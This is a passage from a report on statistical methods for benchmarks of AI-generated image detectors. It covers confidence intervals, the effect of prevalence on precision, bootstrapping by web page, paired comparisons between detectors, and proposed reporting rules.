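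Measures that depend on the benchmark's mix of classes can mislead. F1, for example, combines recall with the share of flagged images that are fake. Gemini's F1 is 74% on WildAIGC-Bench, where almost half the images are fake, but would be 38% if one image in a hundred were fake.

### How certain a score is

The Wilson formula gives these 95% intervals for results on WildAIGC-Bench:

| Result | Score | 95% interval |
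|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fakes flagged | 360 of 600 (60%) | 56–64% |
| Gemini, photographs flagged | 10 of 638 (1.6%) | 0.9–2.9% |
| Gemini, edited pairs correct | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22–61% |
| Kimi-K3, edited pairs correct | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18–57% |
| PE-518, edited pairs correct | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0–16% |

Recall is fairly precise because it is measured on 600 fakes. The 20 pairs are enough to show that Gemini handles edits better than PE-518, but too few to show whether Gemini and Kimi-K3 differ. Measuring a score of 40% to within 5 points would take about 370 pairs.

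When fakes are rare, even a narrow interval for the false-positive rate leaves a wide range for the share of flags that are right. If one image in a hundred is fake, about 42% of Gemini's flags would be right at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and about 17% at 2.9%. This uncertainty alone makes the 28% in the earlier table a rough estimate.

Small strata also limit what users can do with published results. Suppose detector A's 20% score on tampered images came from 20 images. If tampered images had a third of the weight, they would add a margin of error of about 6 points to the overall score. With a weight of 1%, they would add less than 0.2 points.

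These calculations assume that every image is an independent draw, but many images in WildAIGC-Bench come from the same web page. Yu and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap:

1. Draw pages at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Do this separately for fakes and photographs.
2. Keep every image on each drawn page and calculate balanced accuracy.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

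The interval for Gemini is 76.8% to 81.5%, only slightly wider than it would be if the images were independent. The interval for FakeVLM is 54.1% to 63.3%, about 1.7 times as wide as it would be for independent images. FakeVLM flags about half of the photographs, and these come from only 89 pages, so its score depends heavily on which pages the team used.

Gemini's interval overlaps with Kimi-K3's, which runs from 74.8% to 79.5%, but this doesn't settle whether Gemini is better. Both models classified the same images, so the comparison depends on the images where their verdicts differ. Gemini detected 360 fakes, 16 more than Kimi-K3's 344. If their verdicts differed on only 40 fakes, the margin of error on that difference would be about 12, and Gemini's lead would be hard to attribute to chance. If they differed on 120, the margin would be about 21, and chance could easily explain the lead.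 Readers need both models' verdicts on each image to count how many differ.

None of these intervals covers errors in how the builders chose the images, such as the absence of fakes that nobody traced.

### Reporting rules that would make benchmarks comparable

Much of the disagreement between published scores would be easier to interpret if builders followed the same few rules:

1. **Counts:** Report the number of images and the number of errors for every stratum, with photographs and fakes separate. State the weights behind any average.
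2. **Thresholds:** Give results at the threshold that the developers released. For detectors that return scores, add recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, with thresholds set on separate photographs, and the false-positive rate that each threshold actually produced in the test.
3. **ROC AUC:** Compare every generator's fakes with the same photographs, and don't rank verdict-only models by AUC against detectors that return scores.
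4. **Prevalence:** Show what share of flags would be right at several prevalences, such as 50%, 10% and 1%, and not only at the benchmark's own.
5. **Uncertainty:** Resample whole pages, phones or other sources when images share them. For two detectors tested on the same images, give an interval for the difference.

Yu and colleagues already publish overall error counts for every detector, along with intervals that account for shared pages. Ren and colleagues publish a full table of accuracies but do not report photographs and fakes separately, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the ranking instability comes from the mix of classes.

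A single file listing every image's label, stratum and source, with each detector's score or verdict, could meet most of these needs. Readers could then apply their own weights, move the threshold and compare any two detectors on the same images. However, developers could also use the file to tune their detectors to the test. Builders can limit this by keeping some images private and publishing only each detector's error counts on them. A detector that does much better on the public images than on the private ones has probably been tuned to the public ones.
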